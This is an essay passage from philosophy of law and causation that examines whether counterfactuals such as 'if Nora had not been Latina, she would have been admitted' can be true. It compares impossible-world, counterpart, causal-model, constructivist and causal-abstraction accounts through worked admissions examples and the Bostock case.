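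Bernstein also thinks that the same attribute can be essential to one person and not to another. Many trans people regard their gender as an essential part of who they are, while other people can easily imagine having had a different one. Some autistic and Deaf people say that they can't separate themselves from their autism or from Deaf culture. If we take these views at face value, "if I had been a man, that meeting would have been easier" may describe a possible situation when one woman says it and an impossible one when another does. Bernstein calls this impossibility variance. Arithmetic has no parallel, because "if two plus two had been five" is impossible whoever says it.

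The evidence that gender is essential to a person is not very strong. People may find it hard to imagine themselves with another gender even if having one is possible, and Bernstein leaves open whether this difficulty reflects a metaphysical fact. But her case for treating all countersocials alike doesn't depend on the answer. Jacinda, a woman, can wonder whether she would have studied engineering had she not been a woman without first finding out whether her gender is essential to her. It would be strange for her sentence to be trivially true if her gender is essential and an interesting claim if it isn't.

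Bernstein treats these sentences alike by adding impossible worlds to the worlds we compare. An impossible world is a way things could not have been, and we can think of it as an inconsistent set of propositions. A countersocial is then true if its consequent holds in the closest worlds where its antecedent does, whether or not those worlds are possible. Bernstein rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. If Donald Trump is essentially a man, then a world where he is a woman and loses the 2016 election is impossible, but it seems closer to ours than a possible world where Prince William wins it.

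If we allow impossible worlds, Nora's sentence is no longer trivially true, but we still don't know whether it is true. There is an impossible world where she isn't Latina and scores 73, and another where she isn't Latina and scores 65. The sentence's truth depends on which world is closest to ours. Bernstein doubts that Lewis's ranking of miracles and matching facts works for social categories, and she does not offer a full replacement. She does think that changing skin color alone is not enough. For example, people often called Barack Obama "articulate" during his 2008 campaign. To ask whether they would have done so had he not been Black, she thinks we should also change his name, how he presented himself and his political roots on the South Side of Chicago.

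Lewis had another way to avoid the trivial result. He thought that each person exists in only one world, and that what could have happened to Nora depends on her counterparts, the people in other worlds who resemble her closely enough. Which resemblances matter can vary with context. When we discuss an application, someone with Nora's talents and ambitions but different ancestors might count as her counterpart, and the antecedent would then be possible. This account needs no impossible worlds, but it makes what is essential to a person depend on what other people are talking about. Someone who says that her gender is essential to her probably means that it is essential whatever others are discussing.

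### Solving the equations anyway

With a causal model, we don't have to decide any of this. We set A to 0 and solve the equations, whether or not Nora could have been anything but Latina. The table compares the results on the assumption that she could not have been. It uses the equation S = U − 8A and the cutoff of 70, and assumes that in Bernstein's closest worlds Nora's score rises by eight points and the moon stays where it is.

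| If Nora had not been Latina, ... | Lewis, without the flexible counterparts | Bernstein | Causal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| she would have been admitted | True | True | True |
| she would have been turned down | True | False | False |
| the moon would have fallen into the sea | True | False | False, if the model includes the moon |

The causal model gives the intuitive answers and is much simpler than Bernstein's account. It also fits how we reason about discrimination. To find out whether the college would have admitted an applicant with Nora's abilities who wasn't Latina, we don't have to know whether that applicant would have been Nora. Weinberger therefore thinks the relevant question is whether we can vary a person's race independently of their other properties, not whether they would still be the same person. If we couldn't vary race without varying everything else about them, there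 would be no difference between race causing an outcome and race being evidence for one.

But we can solve an equation whatever its variables stand for. Pearl concedes that a result may be well defined in a model and still give us no information about the world. He gives the example that a model may have a prime number of variables, which nobody would call a feature of reality.

The worry about possibility can arise again when we ask which model is correct. On Gallow's account, an equation is correct if it gives the right values throughout a suitable set of possible worlds. Suppose that Nora is Latina in all of them. Then S = U − 8A is correct for her, but so is S = U + 100 − 108A, because the two equations agree whenever A is 1. The first equation implies that she would have scored 73 had she not been Latina, and the second implies 173.

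The natural reply is that the second equation is wrong about other applicants, since the many who are not Latina don't score a hundred points more than the first equation predicts. This is a good reason to prefer the first equation if we assume that what holds for them would hold for Nora. We make similar assumptions whenever we apply a general law to a single case. But then the facts about the other applicants support Nora's counterfactual, and we no longer need a possible world where Nora herself is different.

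One merit of causal models is that we can use them without settling what is essential to Nora, but we still need to say what a change in A would involve. *How I Would have been Differently Treated* quotes Woodward's condition that something can't be a cause in the counterfactual sense if we can't coherently describe the relevant intervention, or can't separate its effects from those of other changes even in thought. This is roughly the right limit. Changing the name on an application form easily meets the condition, but changing someone's ethnicity may not, if being Latina partly consists in having the sort of name, family and schooling that the model lists as separate variables.

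## Can race or sex be changed in a model while the features that constitute it stay fixed?

A causal model can treat Nora's schooling as an effect of her being Latina, just as a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. But if being Latina partly consists in having a certain sort of name and schooling, we can't change whether Nora is Latina while keeping her name and schooling the same. Some philosophers and legal scholars conclude that causal models are the wrong tool for thinking about discrimination.

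### A colour and its shade

Suppose a machine throws out red tiles and keeps blue ones. A model of the machine could have one variable for a tile's colour (red or blue) and another for its exact shade (scarlet, crimson, navy or sky blue). If we intervene to make a scarlet tile's colour blue, its shade stays the same, so the model now describes a tile that is both blue and scarlet, which is impossible.

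We can imagine a rifleman who ignores the captain, so an intervention can break the link between the signal and the shot. But being scarlet is a way of being red, so no intervention could make something scarlet without making it red. A model with separate variables for scarlet and red therefore violates modularity, the assumption that we can set each variable independently of the others, and Beckers's requirement that every combination of values make sense.

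The usual remedy is to leave one of the two variables out. If the model has only colour, we can suppose the tile had been blue without saying which shade, because the machine treats all blues alike. The remedy is harder to apply to race, because a complaint of discrimination may concern both a person's race and the name, schooling or neighbourhood that goes with it.

### The argument from social construction

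In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy makes himself up as a white man and discovers how white people treat one another. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, takes the sketch as evidence that we can get around the practical difficulty of changing someone's race. On this view, the real mistake is to think that race consists only of the signs we use to identify it, such as skin colour. Social constructivists hold instead that social practices and beliefs, rather than biology, make a race or a sex the category it is.

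Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, use Catholicism to illustrate how features can constitute a category. Catholics go to Mass on Sundays, and their church teaches that the Pope is infallible. It would be odd to draw a causal arrow in either direction between "Catholic" and these practices and beliefs. Causes come before their effects, whereas these features make up Catholicism at any given time, much as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. If a model with such arrows were modular, every Catholic could give up Sunday Mass and go to synagogue on Saturdays without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or any of its other effects.

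They think that causal models of sex make the same mistake. In Pearl's model of admissions to Berkeley, an applicant's sex affects which department they choose, and both affect whether they get in. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann regard the fact that mathematics is "a male-y thing" as part of what sex means in our society. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A causal model that includes sex is correct only if we could change any of the other variables, or any arrow out of sex, and sex would still have its remaining effects.
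2. In the sense that matters for discrimination, sex is a social category, and facts such as who usually applies to study mathematics help to make it the category it is.
3. To change those facts is to change the category, which may then have different effects. (Similarly, if we remove a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, what is left is no longer water and behaves differently.)
4. So a model with separate variables for sex and for those facts is incorrect, and no intervention changes sex alone.

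To support the second premise, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it isn't discrimination in the sense that concerns the law, because earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and towards the humanities, we would start to worry about earlobe discrimination, but by then, they say, attached earlobes would no longer be just a physical trait.

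The example shows that sex discrimination is wrong partly because of how society treats women, but not that this treatment is part of what being a woman is. Dropping a lit match is worse in a dry forest than in a wet one, but the dryness of the forest is not part of the match. A defender of causal models can say that sex is a trait with many important social effects, and that these effects explain why it is especially bad to reject people because of their sex.

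It also matters whether a counterfactual changes society or one individual. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann admit that we can easily imagine one Catholic who rejects papal infallibility, and can tell an employer about such a person. They answer that causal models are meant to capture general dependencies, and that one dissenter doesn't change what Catholicism is. This is a good reply to someone who uses a model to predict what would happen if men and women applied to mathematics departments at equal rates. It is less effective against Nora's counterfactual, which changes one applicant and leaves society unchanged. Similarly, a social practice makes certain slips of paper into banknotes, but we can still work out what a shopkeeper would have done if a customer had handed over a blank slip instead.

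The argument does affect Nora if the model includes the features that make her Latina. If having teachers who treated her as Latina is part of her being Latina, then, as with the scarlet tile, we can't suppose that she was not Latina and that they treated her in exactly the same way.

### Constitutive diagrams

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still use diagrams, but constitutive ones, which show the practices, beliefs and patterns that make a social category what it is. In such a diagram for sex, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics would be part of the category instead of an effect of it. The diagram would help us ask how the social meaning of being a woman would change if equal numbers applied.

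They think this is closer to the purpose of discrimination law, which is to change what it means to belong to certain groups. It would also force people to say what they think race or sex is before arguing about what is fair. But the proposal has no counterpart to the rule for interventions, so we can't yet use a constitutive diagram to calculate whether a counterfactual is true. And because the question it raises is about society, a good answer might tell us what to change in schools, but not whether Nora would have got in.

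### One man, two comparisons

Sometimes the features that constitute one another are few enough to list. *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes* (Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman 2020) discusses the arguments that lawyers put to the Supreme Court in *Bostock*. The lawyers disagreed about whether an employer that fires a man who is attracted to men would have fired him if he had been a woman.

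Any two of these facts about a man determine the third: his sex, the sex of the people he is attracted to, and whether those two are the same. So we can't change his sex and keep both of the other facts fixed.

| What we hold fixed | Whom we imagine | Does the employer fire her? |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction to men | A woman attracted to men | No |
| Attraction to one's own sex | A woman attracted to women | Yes |

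The employees' lawyers chose the first comparison and the employers' lawyers chose the second. Each side said it was changing only the man's sex. The algebra gives no reason to prefer either comparison, because we can define sexual orientation in terms of sex and attraction to men, or attraction to men in terms of sex and orientation.

Dembroff and colleagues conclude that the but-for test can't establish whether something is discrimination, because people choose the comparison that fits what they already think an employer may do. Even comparing a man who is attracted to men with a woman who is attracted to men changes more than sex, since only the man goes against what society expects of him.

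The words "if he had been a woman" don't settle which comparison to make, but once we choose one, the answer is determinate. The employer would have kept a woman attracted to men and fired a woman attracted to women, and both sides in court could agree on that.

Dembroff and colleagues want courts to look for social explanations instead of applying the but-for test. If Gideon won't let Oona watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child, her age explains his decision only through what people expect of children. In a sex discrimination case, a court would first establish what norms and stereotypes go with being a man or a woman. It would then determine whether these explain what the employer did, and finally whether acting on them is wrongful.

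This approach can detect discrimination that the but-for test misses. Suppose an employer fires anyone, male or female, who is openly caring and sensitive at work, because he despises whatever he thinks of as effeminate. Changing an employee's sex would not change the outcome, but ideas about women explain the firings. The approach also covers a firm that promotes only people who have never missed a day's work, which disadvantages women because they do more of the caring at home. Dembroff and colleagues accept that the approach collapses the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

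Social explanations probably still need counterfactuals. Saying that norms about children explain Gideon's decision seems to imply that he might have decided differently if the norms had been different. Dembroff and colleagues themselves imagine changing an employee's sex to find out which kinds of behaviour people judge differently in men and women. Their approach mainly replaces an antecedent about the person with one about the norms.

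### Which views of race allow the supposition?

Kasirzadeh and Smart, who supplied the sentence about Nora, raise the problem in a more general form. They think that before anyone supposes that she was not Latina, they should say what they take race to be. They distinguish three views:

- **Biological essentialism:** races are natural groups whose members share inherited features.
- **Scepticism:** there are no races.
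- **Constructivism:** history and power created races, and we should keep the concept in order to fight injustice. On the philosopher Sally Haslanger's version, a racial group is one that society marks out by ancestry and appearance and places in a hierarchy.

Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that counterfactual fairness needs the biological view of race, because only that view lets us treat race as a trait that we can change while the person stays otherwise the same. That view is scientifically outdated. Sceptics deny that there is anything to change. For constructivists, race is real relative to a purpose, and arguably we can't vary it apart from that purpose. Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that social categories may often not allow the changes needed to evaluate such counterfactuals as true or false.

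The other two views seem less restrictive. Someone who doesn't believe in witches can still say that if the villagers hadn't taken a woman for a witch, they wouldn't have drowned her. Similarly, a sceptic about race can ask what the committee would have done if it hadn't taken Nora for Latina. Kasirzadeh and Smart object to this use of perceived race because there is no agreed view of what people perceive. But we only need to know what this committee believed, and we might find out by reading its emails.

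Constructivists insist that races could have been different. On Haslanger's view, Nora would not have been Latina if society had not marked her out and ranked her as it does. That is a large change, and we would have to say much more about it, but it is coherent. Haslanger's concept of race is meant to help fight injustice, and a complaint of discrimination is surely part of that fight.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also worry about which imagined situations are similar enough to ours. Lewis's ranking of miracles and matching facts gives little guidance about social categories. Pearl suggests that people can agree on what is similar because they share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people see the social world from different positions and so form different models of it.

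They therefore ask modellers to answer several questions before using a counterfactual about race or sex. Which view of race are we adopting, and whom did we consult? What have we left out by representing race as a variable? What justifies keeping nearly everything else about the person fixed? Would the counterfactual have the same truth value if we evaluated it with possible worlds instead of a causal model? Could our choice of view make it harder to reduce injustice? A college that had to answer these questions about Nora would at least reveal whether it was holding her test score fixed.

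### A bundle of sticks

One way to decide what to change is to divide race into parts. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose that political scientists treat race as a bundle of separate elements rather than a single unchangeable characteristic. These elements include skin colour, dialect, religion, diet, neighbourhood, wealth, region of ancestry and social status. Nobody can randomly assign people to races, but an experimenter can vary the dialect of a caller who asks about a flat, and a housing programme can move a family to another neighbourhood.

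*Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, a set of slides on the approach, lists three difficulties with treating race as a cause: we can't manipulate it, nearly everything else about a person comes after it, and its meaning is unstable. The slides describe the bundle as a partial solution to the first difficulty. The solution is only partial because some sticks, such as ancestry, are as hard to change as race itself.

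If race is treated as a bundle of elements, its effect may not equal the sum of the effects of changing each element alone. Suppose a panel takes two points off an applicant's mark only if the applicant has both a Spanish surname and a Spanish accent. Changing only the surname raises such an applicant's mark by two points, and so does changing only the accent. These effects add up to four points, but changing both features raises the mark by only two. If the panel instead took two points off for having at least one of these features, changing just one would make no difference to this applicant, while changing both would still raise the mark by two.

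For some purposes, we don't need the effect of the whole bundle. According to *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* (2022), estimates of the effects of race may be a starting point for finding the various mechanisms of racism, which policies can then change. If a college learns that its panel reacts to surnames, it can hide them. But Nora's complaint is about being Latina, so we need a way to get from the effects of the parts to the effect of the whole bundle.

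### Race as a higher-level variable

Mossé and colleagues, whose paper on causal abstraction reported the résumé figures, offer such a way by using two models of the same situation. The lower-level model L has variables for the features that constitute race, and the higher-level model H has a single variable for race. Race and its constituents never appear in the same model, so we never have to set them independently of each other.

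An alignment connects the two models. It assigns each variable X in H a group of variables in L, with no variable in more than one group, and a function that gives the value of X for each combination of values in that group. In the tile example, the alignment assigns shade to colour, and the function maps scarlet and crimson to "red" and navy and sky blue to "blue".

The alignment is useful only if both models agree about what interventions do. They are causally consistent if, for every context, every variable X in H and every value x, the following two procedures give the same result:

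- Set X to x in H and solve the equations of H.
- In L, set the variables in X's group to any values that the function turns into x. Solve the equations of L, then translate the solution into the variables of H.

(The same must hold if we set several variables of H at once.) The word "any" is important. The machine passes this test because it keeps every blue tile. If it kept navy tiles but threw out sky-blue ones, the truth of "if the tile had been blue, the machine would have kept it" would depend on which blue we chose, and no equation in terms of colour alone could be right.

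To apply this to Nora, let N be 1 if the surname on her application suggests that she is Latina, and let T be 1 if her teachers treated her as Latina. S is her test score and P is the mark that the panel gives her. The lower-level model has these equations:

- S = 73 − 8T
- P = S − 2N

The college admits her if P is at least 70. In fact N and T are both 1, so S is 65, P is 63, and the college turns her down.

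Now suppose we align being Latina, A, with N and T together, so that A is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. There are three ways of making A equal 0:

| Surname suggests she is Latina? | Teachers treated her as Latina? | Test score | Panel's mark | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 73 | 73 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 73 | 71 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 65 | 65 | No |

All three are ways for Nora not to be Latina on this alignment, but they lead to different decisions. So the models are not causally consistent, and "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have been admitted" has no single value. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines described this kind of problem in a 2004 paper on ambiguous manipulations.

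We could choose another alignment. If someone counts as not Latina only when N and T are both 0, and the mixed cases count as neither, just the first row remains and the sentence is true. If being Latina is only a matter of how the committee reads her surname, we change N and leave T alone, and the sentence is false. Each alignment reflects a view about what being Latina is, which people can challenge on factual or moral grounds. Mossé and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it shows where people's views about discrimination differ.

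The choice of alignment also determines which effects are direct. An essay published by Phenomenal World (2020) argues that the distinction between direct and indirect effects of race is ambiguous until we say what race is. Nora loses two points because the panel marks her down for her surname, and eight because of how her teachers treated her. If that treatment is an effect of being Latina, two of the ten points are direct and eight are indirect, but if it is part of being Latina, all ten are direct.

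This approach answers the technical part of Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument, since a modular model can include race even if social facts constitute race. But it leaves open which facts those are, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would presumably say that this was always the question.

### From "hard to specify" to "neither true nor false"

Kasirzadeh and Smart claim only that counterfactuals about race may not meet the conditions for being true or false. The "may" matters because a counterfactual can often be true even when we don't know exactly what its antecedent covers. Nobody can say precisely how warm a winter has to be to count as mild, but "if the winter had been mild, the lake would not have frozen solid" can still be true, as long as the lake does not freeze solid under any reasonable definition of "mild".

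The same can happen to Nora. Suppose the college had admitted everyone with a mark of at least 65. With her actual mark of 63, it would still have turned her down, but it would have admitted her in all three rows of the table. "If Nora had not been Latina, she would have been admitted" is then true, even if we never decide between the alignments. (For two models to be causally consistent, the ways of making A equal 0 must agree for every applicant. For Nora's counterfactual, it is enough that they agree for her.)

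With the original threshold of 70, the rows give Nora's counterfactual different truth values. Her sentence may still be true or false, depending on what she means. It is false if she is complaining about how the panel read her surname, and true if she means her treatment as a whole. People often say true things with ambiguous sentences. Hers lacks a truth value only if neither her words nor the context settles which meaning she intends.

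No further specification will help if someone insists on comparing Nora with an applicant who is not Latina but is identical in every other respect, including each of the features that constitute being Latina. That applicant is as impossible as the blue scarlet tile. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is strongest against this comparison, which people often have in mind when they speak of changing race and holding everything else equal.

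### What does a committee perceive?

If it is unclear what to change about Nora, it is tempting to change what the committee thinks of her instead. In a later paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that the same problem comes back inside the committee's heads. Take a study of whether prosecutors charge suspects more readily when they think the suspects are Black. Researchers define the average effect of perceived race as

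E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where Y is 1 if the prosecutor files charges and 0 otherwise, D is the race that the prosecutor perceives (b for Black, w for white), and X is everything else about the case. The formula requires X to be the same on both sides. But when prosecutors take a suspect to be Black, they may also form beliefs about the suspect's income or criminal record. Should these beliefs change along with D, or should they stay fixed?

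If beliefs about someone's income and criminal record are part of perceiving them as Black, a researcher who holds those beliefs fixed removes part of the effect the study is supposed to measure. If the beliefs are separate, a researcher who lets them vary includes effects that don't come from perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find that researchers sometimes hold income and criminal record fixed even when they seem to think that perceiving race involves beliefs about them. The two suspect that these researchers are relying on a moral view, that people with the same income and record deserve the same treatment, and presenting the result as a neutral measurement.

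This is a serious problem for studies that report a single "effect of race". In Nora's case, "if the committee had thought she was not Latina" is also incomplete. The committee may have guessed from her surname that her parents didn't go to college, and we have to say whether it would have guessed the same about an applicant called Nora Smith.

Hu takes the point about morality further in other work. The 2022 talk *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* defends a "thick constructivist" account, on which belonging to a race means occupying the social position that certain statistical regularities indicate. The account is meant to explain when an algorithm that uses something correlated with race is acting on the basis of race itself. *Normative Facts and Causal Structure* argues that causal relations involving categories like race and sex depend partly on moral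 and political facts. *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025) argues that attempts to settle whether sex caused a decision assume what they set out to prove.

The dispute over *Bostock* supports the more modest claim that values may determine which counterfactual we ought to care about, and what we call the effect of sex, without determining whether a fully stated counterfactual is true. Moral views influenced which comparison each side chose, and each side called its own choice the effect of sex. But the two sides could agree on what the employer would have done with each imagined woman without agreeing about morality.

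### Should we suspend judgement?

In *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, Tolbert recommends a different kind of caution. Tolbert argues that it is reasonable to withhold judgement on whether race causes anything, because we can't rule out other explanations of what we observe. This is a thesis about knowledge, not a claim that race has no effects or that claims about its effects lack truth values. Tolbert gives two main reasons for withholding judgement.

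One is a lack of overlap between groups. To estimate the effect of A while adjusting for other facts X, we need

P(A = a | X = x) > 0

for every value a and every relevant x, a condition that statisticians call positivity. Suppose no Latina applicant in Nora's district went to a private school. The college's records then can't show how it treats Latina applicants from private schools. Segregation and discrimination create such gaps, so the more unjust a society is, the harder it is to measure what race does there. Tolbert suggests that this gives us a further reason to repair the injustice.

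One could object that schooling and wealth come after race, so we shouldn't adjust for them when estimating its total effect. Tolbert answers that, on Haslanger's view, wealth and neighbourhood also help to create races, so the causal arrows run both ways. But this answer seems to confuse causes at different times. The poverty of earlier generations may have helped to make a group into a race, and a person's membership of that race may then affect how much she earns. If we use separate variables for the past and the present, the model contains no causal loop.

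The other reason is ambiguity. The category "Black" in American income statistics includes recent immigrants from Nigeria, many of them highly educated, and descendants of people enslaved in the United States, whose families have had far less chance to build wealth. An average over both groups may not describe either one. Tolbert compares this with advice to exercise for fifteen minutes a day, which may reduce stress if people go jogging but not if they lift weights.

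This is a good reason to distrust a single figure for the effect of race, but not always a reason to withhold judgement about whether there is an effect. The three ways for Nora not to be Latina raise her mark by two, eight or ten points. If the equations are right, being Latina lowered her mark, though we can't say by how much.
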